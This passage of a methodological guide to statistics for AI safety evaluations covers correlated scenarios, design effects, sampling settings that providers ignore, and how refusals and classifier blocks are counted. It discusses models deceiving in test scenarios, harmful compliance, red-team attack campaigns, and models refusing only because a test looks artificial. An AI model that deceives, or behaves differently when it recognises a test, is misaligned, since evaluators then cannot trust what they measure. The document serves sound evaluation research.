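All six of A's bad responses came from scenarios 1 and 2. If the researchers had not written scenario 1, A's rate would have been 12.5% (2 of 16). Leaving out scenario 2 instead would have made it 25%, and leaving out any one of the other three would have made it 37.5%. B's rate varies less, between 37.5% and 50%. The comparison between the models depends just as much on the choice of scenarios, because without scenario 3 both would have misbehaved in 6 of 16 responses and the researchers would have reported a tie in the draft.

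A's 30% could come from a model that misbehaves occasionally in any situation, but the counts show one that misbehaves reliably in a particular situation and perhaps not at all in others. A company that never encounters anything like scenarios 1 and 2 might therefore have little to worry about, while one that encounters scenario 1 every day should expect far more misbehavior than the 30% suggests.

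### Why eight effective trials are not eight trials

Kaur advises against correcting A's interval by putting the effective sample size into an exact binomial formula, because the exact method of Clopper and Pearson requires whole numbers of independent trials and events. Thirty percent of 8 is 2.4 events, which isn't a possible count. Rounding down to 2 out of 8 gives an interval from 3% to 65%, and rounding up to 3 gives one from 9% to 76%.

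The design effect corrects only the variance of the rate, but an exact interval depends on the probability of every possible count. Eight independent trials don't produce the same probabilities as twenty correlated ones, so using a fractional formula wouldn't make the interval exact. For 0 out of 20, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 13.9% if the responses are independent, compared with 31% for 0 out of 8 independent trials.

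A beta-binomial model lets each scenario have its own rate and assumes that those rates follow a Beta distribution. With ρ fixed at 0.5, it gives a bound of 26% for the same clean result, so the effective sample size shortcut is too pessimistic by five points in this case. Both calculations still roughly double the original bound, and Kaur accepts the shortcut as a first approximation.

For a final report, Kaur asks for two intervals. The first is the exact interval on the actual counts. The second comes from either a beta-binomial model or generalized estimating equations, a method that estimates the average rate and allows for correlation within groups. The second interval is for claims about new scenarios, though both methods of computing it have problems when there are only a few groups.

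### A test with 896 pairs and 17 items

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) gives an unusually clear example. The study tested Apertus, an open Swiss language model, and five other model families for several kinds of failure, including stereotyping. The stereotype test used 17 items. Each describes two people who differ in one attribute, such as nationality, and asks which one did something, although the text doesn't settle it. In one item, one of two fathers keeps his daughter out of swimming lessons, and the model can answer that there isn't enough information.

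The 17 items contain 28 contrasts because some items compare several groups. Otroshi Shahreza put each contrast in four languages, with a negative and a positive version of the question, two sets of names and two answer formats, which makes 28 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 896 cases. The study calls these cases pairs because the models answered each one with the options in both orders. The models ran at temperature 0, so the repetition came from rewording each item rather than from sampling several responses to the same wording. Reworded versions of an item can be as strongly correlated as repeated responses.

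Across the model versions tested, the median design effect was 15.3, and the range was 4.6 to 34.8. Dividing 896 by 15.3 gives an effective sample size of 59. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, the design effect was 22 and the effective sample size was about 40. With about 53 pairs per item, a correlation (ρ) of only roughly 0.28 is enough to produce a design effect of 15.

Apertus 8B chose the stereotyped answer in 28% of pairs. If the 896 pairs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 25% to 31%. Otroshi Shahreza used a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole items with all their versions, and got an interval from 14% to 41%. The interval is wider because the rate varied greatly between items; it was 0% on four items and 75% on another. Three of the 17 items accounted for 146 of the 248 failures, and without those three the overall rate would have been about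 17%.

Although the interval was wider, Otroshi Shahreza's item-by-item comparison still showed that Apertus 8B stereotyped significantly more than each of the nine models with rates of 15% or less. Otroshi Shahreza makes no claims about individual attributes because five of them appeared in only one item each.

The study's limitations statement usefully gives the figure of about 60 independent pairs, but it describes the 896 pairs as if they made up all the experiments, when they belong only to the stereotype test. The main confidentiality test, in which a user tries to get another person's records by asking the model to correct a wrong entry, had 270 requests spread over 90 scenarios. Its design effect was only 1.1, so its effective sample size was 247. A reader who applied the caveat to that test would discount its results far too much. Limitations statements should give the effective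 sample size for each test.

### Claude 2's missing numerator

Readers can't calculate a design effect from the figures published in the Claude 2 model card. It reports four flagged prompts out of 328, but the judge scored five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all.

The model answered each of the 328 prompts five times, and four prompts yielded at least one flagged case. If the prompts are independent, this gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt, which isn't the rate per response.

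The card gives one clue to the rate per response. It says the model went wrong in about half of its sampled responses to one flagged prompt, which Kaur reads as a verbal description of intra-cluster correlation. If about half means two or three of the five responses, and one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, then the four flagged prompts produced between 5 and 18 harmful responses, a rate of 0.3% to 1.1% per response. This barely narrows the earlier range of 0.24% to 1.2%. Anthropic could have settled the matter by publishing the number of harmful responses to each of the four flagged prompts.

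### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, for tests with related questions. Let y be 1 for a response that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't. Apart from a minor small-sample adjustment, the formula is

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ over scenarios of [Σ over responses of (y − p̂)]²)

The inner sum adds the deviations within each scenario before the total is squared, so deviations in the same direction reinforce one another. For A, the five inner sums are 2.8, 0.8, −1.2, −1.2 and −1.2. Their squares add up to 12.8, and √12.8/20 is about 0.18, the 18 points given earlier.

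The correction for clustering can be large. Miller applied it to results from Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

The method assumes that scenarios are independent and that there are enough of them for the central limit theorem to apply. The tests Miller used had at least 250 groups. With only five scenarios, the method fails in much the same way as the ordinary formula does with five trials. A's 95% interval runs from −5% to 65%, and a common small-sample correction based on the t distribution widens this to −26% to 86%. B's clustered standard error is about 9 points, smaller than the 11 points for independent responses, because B's counts were similar in four of the five scenarios. That similarity is much more likely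 to be luck than a sign that B's rate is precise.

Miller also advises comparing models question by question, since the same questions are often difficult for both models and subtracting their scores removes some of this shared variation. Doing so here reduces the standard error of the difference between A and B from 20 points to about 17, which is still far too large to detect a difference of 10 points. Otroshi Shahreza's item-by-item comparisons used a sign-flip test, which calculates how often a gap this large would appear if each item were equally likely to favour either model. The five scenarios here allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, even if B had behaved worse in every scenario.

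### Hierarchical and mixed models

Another approach is to model the differences between scenarios directly. A simple version is

ln[p(s)/(1 − p(s))] = μ + u(s)

where μ sets the typical rate and u(s) is how far scenario s departs from it. The logarithm keeps every rate between 0% and 100%. The model assumes that the u(s) come from a common distribution, normally a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates its spread from the data. Statisticians call this a mixed model, a multilevel model or a hierarchical model.

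HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, fits such models by Bayesian methods. *HiBayES* explains that evaluation data have layers, with repeats inside questions and questions inside subject areas, and that simple methods average over these layers. A hierarchical model keeps the layers and uses partial pooling. It would put A's rate in scenario 1 somewhat below the observed 100%, because the results from the other scenarios make such an extreme rate less plausible.

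Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) claim in *HiBayES* that partial pooling gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. This would help with tests of AI agents, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. But it depends on having other groups of data to borrow information from. The invented evaluation has many responses per scenario but very few scenarios, so it provides little information about how much scenarios differ.

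A Bayesian analyst has to supply a prior distribution for that spread, and with only five scenarios the prior strongly affects the result. If it concentrates on values that correspond to a ρ of about 0.2, A's standard error is around 13 points. If it favours values near 0.8, the standard error is around 19. Luettgau and colleagues see choosing a prior as a way to make assumptions explicit, which is fair, but readers then need to see the prior and how much the result changes under a different one. The analyst also has to check that the fitting procedure, which explores possible values by random sampling, has converged, and Luettgau and colleagues consider this check difficult.

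Keller and colleagues used generalized linear mixed models to analyse 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST, the mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. They also estimated the difficulty of each question, which can help to identify faulty ones. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions about the data, and NIST claims it only for mixed models that are well specified.

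Five scenarios are too few to check those assumptions. Without a prior, a mixed model can also estimate the spread between scenarios as exactly zero, and it then treats all responses as independent. This would happen with B's 20 responses, because B's scenario counts vary less than chance alone would usually produce. Arawjo notes that mixed models are hard to fit to small samples, and that Keller and colleagues themselves acknowledge the limits of any frequentist method on very small benchmarks. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

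All of these methods assume that the scenarios behave like a random sample from the population the researchers care about. In practice, someone usually wrote them to elicit the behaviour, and no standard error accounts for that. With five scenarios, it is sensible to limit the claim to those five and publish the results for each. To estimate a general rate, researchers need to write more scenarios.

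### An attack campaign is one trial

Dependence is strongest when a person adapts each prompt to the model's last answer. An expert who sends a hundred probes this way has run one trial by Kaur's count, because the probes are neither independent nor alike. A second trial would require restarting the whole procedure with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

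When a campaign fails, counting its probes as independent trials makes a large difference. A hundred independent trials without a success would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 3%. One failed campaign puts the upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns at 95%, and five put it at 45%. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these calculations in their own favour by counting probes as trials. A failed campaign may still be good evidence of safety if similar campaigns usually succeed against unsafe models.

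### What to disclose about dependence

Reports should give the number of scenarios and the number of responses per scenario next to every rate, as Miller suggests for questions and the groups they come from. For example, "6 of 20 responses, from 5 scenarios with 4 responses each" stops readers from assuming 20 independent trials. If the number of responses varies between scenarios, the report should give the range and specify whether the average weights scenarios or responses equally.

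Reports should also say whether a person or a language model wrote the scenarios, and identify any shared templates, translations and rewordings. Twenty scenarios that differ only in the characters' names are closer to one scenario than to twenty. Kaur warns that many benchmarks grow from a modest number of templates and paraphrases, which makes the scenarios correlated and the real number of groups smaller than it looks.

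A limitations statement needs a separate sentence on how the scenarios were selected. If the researchers wrote twelve scenarios and kept the five that produced the most misbehaviour in a pilot, the observed rate will tend to be higher than the rate over all twelve. Selecting this way can be sensible for finding failures, but it makes the result a poor estimate of how common they are.

The most important thing to report is each model's result on each scenario, with a numerator and denominator. Five rows fit easily in the main text, and a longer list can go in an appendix, where Otroshi Shahreza put the rates for all 17 items. Readers can then estimate ρ themselves, reweight the scenarios to match their own use, or check whether the conclusion holds without one of them.

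## Control over sampling settings

In the invented evaluation, the researchers set B's temperature to 0. Suppose they left A at its maker's defaults. The draft report mentions neither choice, although each could have changed the results. A measured rate applies only to the settings used, because the same model can have a very different rate under others.

### How a model draws its output

Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software that runs the model converts the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, and adds it to the text. Each new set of scores depends on the text so far, so one early draw can change the rest of the response.

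Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours tokens with high scores. If token i has the score zᵢ, a temperature of T gives it the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the first token of a model's answer to a harmful request can only be "Sorry", "Sure" or "Well", with scores of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, and that the model complies whenever it starts with "Sure" and never otherwise.

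| Temperature | "Sorry" | "Sure" (complies) | "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The formula doesn't work at a temperature of 0, because it would divide by zero, so the software simply picks the token with the highest score. The compliance rate then ranges from 0% to 31% although the model and the prompt stay the same. (Higher temperatures also give an attacker who can try many times a wider range of responses to choose from.)

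Lowering the temperature pushes the rate in each scenario towards 0% or 100%, and the average over scenarios can move either way, so the result at temperature 0 is not simply the model's "real" behaviour with the noise taken out. If "Sure" had scored 2 and "Sorry" 1, for example, the model would have complied 66.5% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0. In Okumura's study of causal caution, Gemini 3.1 Pro was cautious in 4 of its 60 management responses, all from a single scenario that it answered ten times. If its output had been completely fixed, those ten responses would have been identical, and its rate would have been 0% or 16.7% instead of 6.7%, assuming the other fifty stayed the same.

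Top-p removes unlikely tokens before the draw. It keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "Sorry" and "Sure" together reach 91%, so "Well" drops out and the compliance rate rises to 26.9%. At 0.6, only "Sorry" is left and the model never complies. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

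A seed is the starting number for the software's random number generator. If the seed and the probabilities are the same, the software makes the same draws, which helps in repeating a run. The seed doesn't change the probabilities, so it doesn't affect the rate a study is meant to estimate.

Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning effort setting controls how much. The answer depends on that reasoning, so changing the effort can change the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, whereas temperature and top-p only change how the software uses those scores. No formula predicts whether more reasoning will make a given behaviour more or less common.

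The limit on output length matters too. Okumura capped responses at 1,000 tokens, though GPT 5.5 did not accept the same parameter. A response that reaches the cap stops mid-sentence, so the judge never sees any warning that would have come at the end.

### Whether a setting took effect

Researchers who run a model on their own computers can set its sampling settings and check that the software applied them. With a hosted model, they can only send values and rely on the provider to use them. If they send nothing, the provider's defaults apply.

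A provider may also reject the value and return an error, so the researchers notice the problem immediately. Most will then delete the setting and run the model at its default. The report misstates the setting only if its methods section still gives the value they first tried.

It is more dangerous when a provider accepts the request but ignores the setting. The responses look normal and the researchers' logs record a temperature of 0, so the researchers unknowingly report a setting that was never applied.

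Anthropic has restricted sampling settings in stages. In 2025, it told developers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would accept temperature or top-p but not both. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, and Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can also do so. Anthropic also removed the three parameters from the methods for sending messages in version 1.0 of its Python library. TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model* quotes Anthropic's explanation that these parameters "are not used in newer models". The older Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts them, since Anthropic warned in November that text generated with non-default values might not carry its watermark.

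OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, an API reference page, says that parameter support can differ by model, "particularly for newer reasoning models". In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer who had requested a temperature of 0.2 posted an error message saying that the model supported only the default value of 1. Another user reported the same restriction on OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. These reports don't show how OpenAI's latest models or Google's Gemini models handle the setting, so researchers need to check each model when they run it.

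Whether a sampling setting causes an error or is ignored can depend on the service used to reach the model. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a user of the code editor Cursor got an error when the request included a temperature. OpenRouter, a reseller, tells customers that it will silently ignore temperature, top-p and top-k for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, and that the request will still succeed. A team could therefore send the same temperature to the same model through two services and get an error from one and a full set of plausible results from the other.

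Reasoning effort has had the same problem. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its own reasoning-effort parameter for Claude 4.6 and newer models, although customers could set effort through a different parameter. Researchers who used the ignored parameter to compare low and high effort in May would have run the same setting twice and probably concluded that effort made no difference.

Software between the researchers and the provider can also hide differences in how models handle sampling settings. TanStack, a developer of programming libraries, moved temperature out of its general settings. Its *sampling options to model options* explains that some reasoning models ignore temperature, and that a single setting for every model "papered over those differences".

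Sometimes the response includes the setting that was actually used. When Anthropic removed a faster mode from Opus 4.6, requests for that mode ran at standard speed without an error, but a field in each response gave the actual speed. Such fields are worth saving along with the text. If there is no field for temperature, researchers can send one prompt twenty times at temperature 0 and twenty times without the setting. If both sets vary equally, the provider is probably ignoring the setting.

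### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output

Even if a provider applies a temperature of 0, repeated requests can produce different text. The sampler always picks the highest-scoring token, but the scores can vary slightly between requests.

Part of the reason is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The answer is 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 0.1.

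Rounding alone wouldn't cause variation if the computer always added the numbers in the same order. In a September 2025 passage quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributed the variation mainly to the changing load on the server. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the server carries out its sums. The text a researcher gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the company argued that the calculation behind each token usually contains no step where the finishing order matters.

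Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. All the outputs matched when the runs used software that does the arithmetic the same way at every batch size, which added about 34% overhead. Morph markets a code-editing model for its consistency, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. Researchers who run an open model themselves can install such software, but customers of a hosted model are limited to what the provider offers.

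Rounding errors are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. They have the largest effect at temperature 0, which researchers choose to avoid randomness. If "Sorry" scored 2.0000 and "Sure" scored 1.9999, an error of 0.0002 could reverse their order, and at temperature 0 the model would comply instead of refusing. At temperature 1, the same error would change the chance of compliance by less than 0.01 percentage points.

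### The same answer today, a different one next week

Repeating a request several times in one afternoon may not reveal how much results vary from day to day. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested whether two models keep to reference material that covers only part of a user's question. In earlier runs at temperature 0, the results mostly agreed within a day but shifted between days. One case received the same verdicts in 9 of 10 runs on one day, then the opposite answer in all three runs six days later.

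If the chance of each answer had stayed the same and the runs were independent, a split this uneven would have occurred at most about 1.4% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because Mohammadi presumably picked this case for its striking result. Mohammadi doesn't say which model was involved or what caused the change. Possible causes include a different server load and a change to the model or its software.

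Either way, a researcher who ran the case only on the first day would have seen 90% agreement and considered the answer settled. Mohammadi writes that temperature 0 "gave agreement, not stability". Runs from the same day can be correlated, just as responses to the same scenario can, so these thirteen runs may be little more informative than two independent ones. Three runs on each of four days would have been more informative for roughly the same effort.

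Because of this experience, Mohammadi ran the main study at default temperature, with five responses to each of 30 cases. These repeated responses show how much a model's answers vary within a day. However, all 600 responses came from 9 November 2026, so the confidence intervals, which Mohammadi calculated by resampling the 30 cases, don't include variation between days. Mohammadi doesn't list this among the study's limitations.

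### For and against defaults

Okumura also left temperature at each provider's default and gives two reasons. Defaults are close to how people use the models, and a temperature of 0 would defeat the purpose of collecting ten responses to each prompt. Both are good reasons, though intermediate temperatures would also have produced varied responses. Defaults are also the only option for a model that allows no other setting.

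The argument from real use has limits because Okumura sent prompts without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company normally adds when it builds a product on a model. The results apply to developers who send bare requests. A finished product may use different instructions and settings.

Defaults also change. In 2025, Anthropic's *Release Notes* announced that the default top-p had moved from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, to improve answers and reduce errors with tools. The new value can remove up to 1% of the probability at each token. This would have no visible effect in most studies, but it could eliminate a rare behaviour that begins with an unlikely token. Because Anthropic announced the change, a researcher who recorded the date of each run can work out which value applied. If a provider changes a default without announcing it, the researcher can't work out the value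 from the date.

Defaults can differ between successive models from the same maker. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, reasoning effort defaults to medium on Opus 5.5, whereas it defaulted to high on Opus 5. If a study compared the two models at their defaults and found more misbehaviour in one, the cause could be the model or the effort level. Setting both to high wouldn't fully solve this, because Opus 5.5 tends to reason more than Opus 5 at the same level. Researchers also can't turn reasoning off in both models, because Opus 5.5 doesn't allow it.

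Two models sampled at a temperature of 0.7 don't necessarily produce equally varied output, because temperature rescales each model's own scores, and one model's scores may be much further apart than the other's. The right setting depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A comparison at default settings is suitable for a company that will send requests without changing them. To find out whether one model is more prone to misbehave than another, researchers would do better to test both at several settings and see whether the ranking holds.

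Okumura's limitations statement covers sampling settings better than most. Okumura acknowledges that providers may not publish their defaults and may change them without notice. Reproducing the numbers strictly would therefore require the same or equivalent model versions, interfaces and conditions. Okumura also recommends that follow-up studies fix the temperature to make results more reproducible and comparisons between models fairer.

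That recommendation was already hard to follow when Okumura made it in June 2026, because one of the four models, Opus 4.7, accepts only its default temperature. A follow-up study could set the other three to that temperature, if their makers allowed it, but could not test all four at a different one, such as 0.

Okumura also doesn't say which results the limitation affects. The main finding is that caution fell by more than 80 percentage points in every model between the academic and the management framing. Each model ran under its own defaults in both cases, so differences between providers can't explain that fall. The limitation matters more for the comparison between models. Okumura found no significant difference among the four under the management framing, but unequal defaults could have hidden or exaggerated a difference.

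The study's second experiment provides a rough check on how stable its rates were, because Okumura sent the same management prompts again at default settings before asking the models to reconsider.

| Model | Cautious responses, first experiment | Cautious responses, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 60 | 11 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| GPT 5.5 | 10 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
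| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |

Okumura attributes the small differences to random variation. The repeat suggests that the rates were fairly stable during the study, but it can't show what would happen at other temperatures or if the defaults changed.

### Model B at a requested temperature of 0

In the invented evaluation, the researchers missed a sign that a temperature of 0 had not made B's output deterministic. If it had, the four responses to each scenario would have been identical, and the judge should have given them the same verdict. But B misbehaved in two of the four responses in each of scenarios 1 to 4.

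The researchers should first read the responses. If the text was the same and only the verdicts differed, the judge caused the difference. If the text differed, the reseller may have ignored the setting, or rounding on the server may have changed which of several nearly tied tokens ranked first. Responses that differ because of rounding would usually share an opening, while responses sampled at a higher temperature would tend to differ much sooner. The model may also have changed if the researchers collected the responses on different days. An ignored setting seems the most likely explanation, because near-ties would be unlikely to split the behaviour evenly in four out of five scenarios.

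This affects the 40% in the draft. If B's output had really been fixed, all its responses to each of the four split scenarios would have had the same result, and its rate on these scenarios could have been anything from 0% to 80%. A's four responses to scenario 2 were also split, so with fixed output its rate would have been 20% or 40%, assuming its other scenarios stayed the same. Either model could therefore have ranked higher.

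The researchers can report that they requested a temperature of 0 and that the varied responses suggest it did not take effect. Describing B's 40% as a rate at temperature 0 would not fix the problem. For a fair comparison, they would need to rerun both models, either at default settings or at settings they have confirmed both providers apply.

### What to disclose about settings

Reports should list the settings the researchers requested for each model and, separately, the ones the provider accepted. The list should cover temperature, top-p, top-k, seed, reasoning effort and the limit on output length. If the researchers left a setting at its default, they should say so and give the value if the provider publishes it. They should also say how they know a setting took effect, for instance from a field in the response or a test with repeated prompts. If they don't know, one sentence saying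 so is enough.

The exact version of the model matters as much as its settings. Makers often offer a dated name, which refers to one snapshot of the model, and an undated name that they can point to a newer version. OpenAI lists both kinds for GPT-5.5, but only an undated name for GPT-6 Astra. When no dated name exists, the dates of the runs are the best substitute. Even with a precise name, a study may not be repeatable for long, because makers retire old models. Anthropic withdrew Opus 4.1 from its interface in August 2026, although researchers can apply for continued access.

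Reports should give the date of every run, the number of runs and the number of separate days. Ten runs on one day and two runs on each of five days produce the same number of responses, but only the second schedule can show whether the result holds from day to day. Mohammadi sets a good example by giving the dated name of the Claude model, the versions of the software used to send requests, and the dates of both the runs and the second round of judging. The one gap is temperature, which Mohammadi reports as "default temperature" for two models from different makers without giving either value.

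## Refusals, blocked requests and missing answers

In the invented evaluation, Model A refused 8 of its 20 requests, and the researchers counted those refusals as if A had answered and behaved well, which gave the draft's figure of 30%. If they had left the refusals out, A's rate would have been 6 of 12, or 50%, which is worse than B's 40%. They don't mention this choice in the draft, although it changes which model looks safer.

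### How a trial ends without an answer

A trial can fail to produce a usable answer for many reasons. The table shows what researchers testing a recent Claude model would find in their records.

| What happened | What the records contain |
|---|---|
| The model refuses | Ordinary text with a normal ending |
| The model complies with part of the request | Ordinary text with a normal ending |
| The model returns nothing | No text, with a normal ending |
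| A safety classifier blocks the request or the output | A successful response with the stop reason "refusal", and either no text or part of an answer |
| The request fails a validation check | An error with the code 400 |
| The output reaches a length limit | Text that breaks off, with a stop reason that names the limit |
| The connection or the server fails | An error such as 429 (too many requests) or 500 (server fault), or no reply |
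| The judge can't interpret the response | A complete response with no verdict |

Each response has a stop reason field that records why the output ended. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the value "refusal" means that a classifier, a separate program that looks for policy violations, has intervened. A model that declines in its own words produces ordinary text instead, so researchers who only count stop reasons would miss those refusals. However, Anthropic states in a billing guide for Claude Fable 5 that both kinds of refusal carry the "refusal" stop reason. Because the two documents conflict, researchers should save the field and also read the text.

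A blocked request is easy to overlook because it isn't reported as an error. Anthropic's API returns it with the same success code as a normal answer, and in a large batch it is marked "succeeded". If the researchers' software checks only for errors, it will pass an empty response to the judge. A judge checking for deception will probably mark the empty response as not deceptive, so the block will be counted as good behaviour.

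Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a classifier can also stop an answer partway through, and advises developers to discard the partial text. Another field usually names the policy area, such as cyber or biological harm, though harmless work can trigger these categories too. One category covers prompts that ask the model to write out its internal reasoning, for example in a scratchpad before the answer. Tests of deception often ask for this, so a classifier could block a scenario because of its format rather than any deceptive content.

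An empty response can have causes other than a refusal or a block. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes cases in which Claude returns two or three tokens with no content because it treats its turn as complete, typically after using a tool. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, 860 of 36,227 responses in one run were failures, and all scored zero. One model, Ministral Reasoning, accounted for 757 of them. Its failed records contained token identifiers but no readable answer, which looks more like a technical fault than a lack of literary skill. A zero is still a fair score from the point of view of a user who needed an answer, but it is weak evidence about the model's knowledge.

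Providers also use different names for the same event. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) lists "content_filter" for interfaces modelled on OpenAI's, and "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" for Google's. Software that recognises only Anthropic's term, "refusal", would report no blocks for any other provider's models. Testing software can also rename the event. Inspect, an evaluation tool made by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records Anthropic's "refusal" as "content_filter".

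### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Even when a model answers in ordinary text, people can disagree about whether it refused. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) gives the example of a model that says an activity is illegal and suggests legal alternatives, but never declines the request. The response is acceptable and should not be labelled a refusal, but annotators may disagree about the label. A report that counts only outright refusals will count this response as compliance unless it has a separate category for partial answers.

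Detecting refusals automatically adds errors. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI". This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it would also flag a full answer that contained one of the phrases and miss a refusal in unusual words. The definition given to a judge can also be too broad. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of censorship, the refusal category included error messages, so a technical fault could be mistaken for moderation.

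The choice of judge can greatly change the number of responses counted as refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested how models respond to biological research prompts, and in a side experiment three language models judged the same 2,298 responses. One judge marked 58.1% of them as non-responsive, while the others marked 17.3% and 10.5%. The researchers read the disputed responses and found long technical answers, so the first judge was wrong. They then removed the "non-responsive" label from their definition of refusal for that experiment and disclosed the change. Under the broader definition, which included the label, refusal rates were higher for models from makers other than Anthropic, but the direction of the main findings stayed the same. If the paper had used only the first judge, readers could not have noticed the problem.

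Counting refusals as unreadable output can exaggerate how often a model fails to follow the required format. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested language models as judges, and one task was to choose the more relevant of two passages from a medical collection. On this task, 1,000 calls to a Claude Sonnet model produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 responses that the software couldn't read. Counting all 417 calls without a verdict as format failures would give a failure rate of 41.7%. The correct rate is 22.4%, or 168 of the 751 calls that the model didn't refuse. The two problems also need different remedies, since a clearer format instruction might fix unreadable output but wouldn't prevent a refusal.

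The paper's definition of a refusal covers only responses that the provider flags, so most of the 249 refusals were probably blocked requests. Refusals in ordinary text would have been counted as unreadable, so the 22.4% unreadable figure may include some.

### When a refusal is the result

When a study measures compliance with harmful requests, a refusal is the outcome the researchers are looking for, and the trial belongs in the denominator as a non-event. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a study of how conversational AI reproduces the language of perpetrators, fixed its denominators in advance. Each model received 1,600 prompts, and the non-refusal rate was always a share of all 1,600.

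In an opinion survey or a personality questionnaire, a refusal usually means that the answer is missing. If a model declines to say whether it enjoys parties, the refusal can't be scored as introversion. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), which gave models a personality questionnaire, treated refusals as missing and did not fill them in. In the default runs of one Llama model, the refusal rate alone would badly understate how much data was lost. Only 37 of 1,500 answers, about 2.5%, were refusals, but a personality factor needed at least 14 valid answers out of 16, and one invalid factor excluded the whole profile, so the study kept only 10 of the 15 profiles.

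Researchers sometimes replace missing answers with a guess. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in which models choose between two options, excluded refusals in its main analysis and also ran a version that replaced them with the most common answer to the same item. Suppose a model picks option A in four runs, picks B in two and refuses in four. Excluding the refusals gives 67% for A, while replacing them gives 80%, because every refusal is counted as an A. Replacement therefore tends to make a model's values look more settled than they are, so it would be a poor default. It is still useful as a check on the main result, which is how *GYROval* used it.

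A study can need different rules for refusals in different tasks. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* counted refusals as correct in its disinformation task, where declining is the right response. It filtered them out of its three question-answering tasks, where a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer.

Refusals are harder to classify in tests of deception. Suppose a scenario casts the model as a sales agent for a product with a hidden defect. If the model replies that it won't conceal the defect from a customer, it has refused to deceive, which answers the researchers' question. If it replies that it would prefer not to take part in a role-play, the researchers learn little about what it would do as a real sales agent.

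Counting both replies as non-deceptive, because neither deceives a customer, is reasonable if the deployed model would refuse in the same circumstances. But a company that uses the model to sell things will give it a product list and a customer, not an artificial story about a defect, and the model may never meet anything that triggers a refusal. If the refusal was a reaction to the test, counting it as honesty means the score includes behaviour that customers would never see. Dropping the refusal, however, could discard a case where the model declined because the situation called for a lie.

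*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways to handle refusals in tests of persuasion, where researchers have no common protocol for them. Scoring refusals as zero reflects what users of the deployed model would get, while leaving them out reflects only how persuasive the model is when it agrees to try. The paper recomputes every ranking both ways. That seems the best approach for tests of deception too, provided that researchers also read the refusals and report how many were objections to the deception and how many to the test.

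### Three rates for model A

The two rules are connected by a simple formula. Let r be the share of trials that the model refuses, and q the rate of the behaviour in the trials it answers. If a refusal counts as a non-event, then

rate over all trials = (1 − r) × q

Model A refused 40% of requests and had a rate of 50% on the rest, so its rate over all requests is 0.6 × 50% = 30%. Dropping refusals can never lower a model's rate, and it raises the rate most for models that refuse often. Model B refused nothing, so its rate is 40% whether or not refusals are counted.

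| How the researchers treat A's 8 refusals | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as non-events | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Drop them | 6 of 12 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Use only the scenarios that both models answered | 6 of 12 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Assume nothing about them | 30% to 70% | 8 of 20 (40%) |

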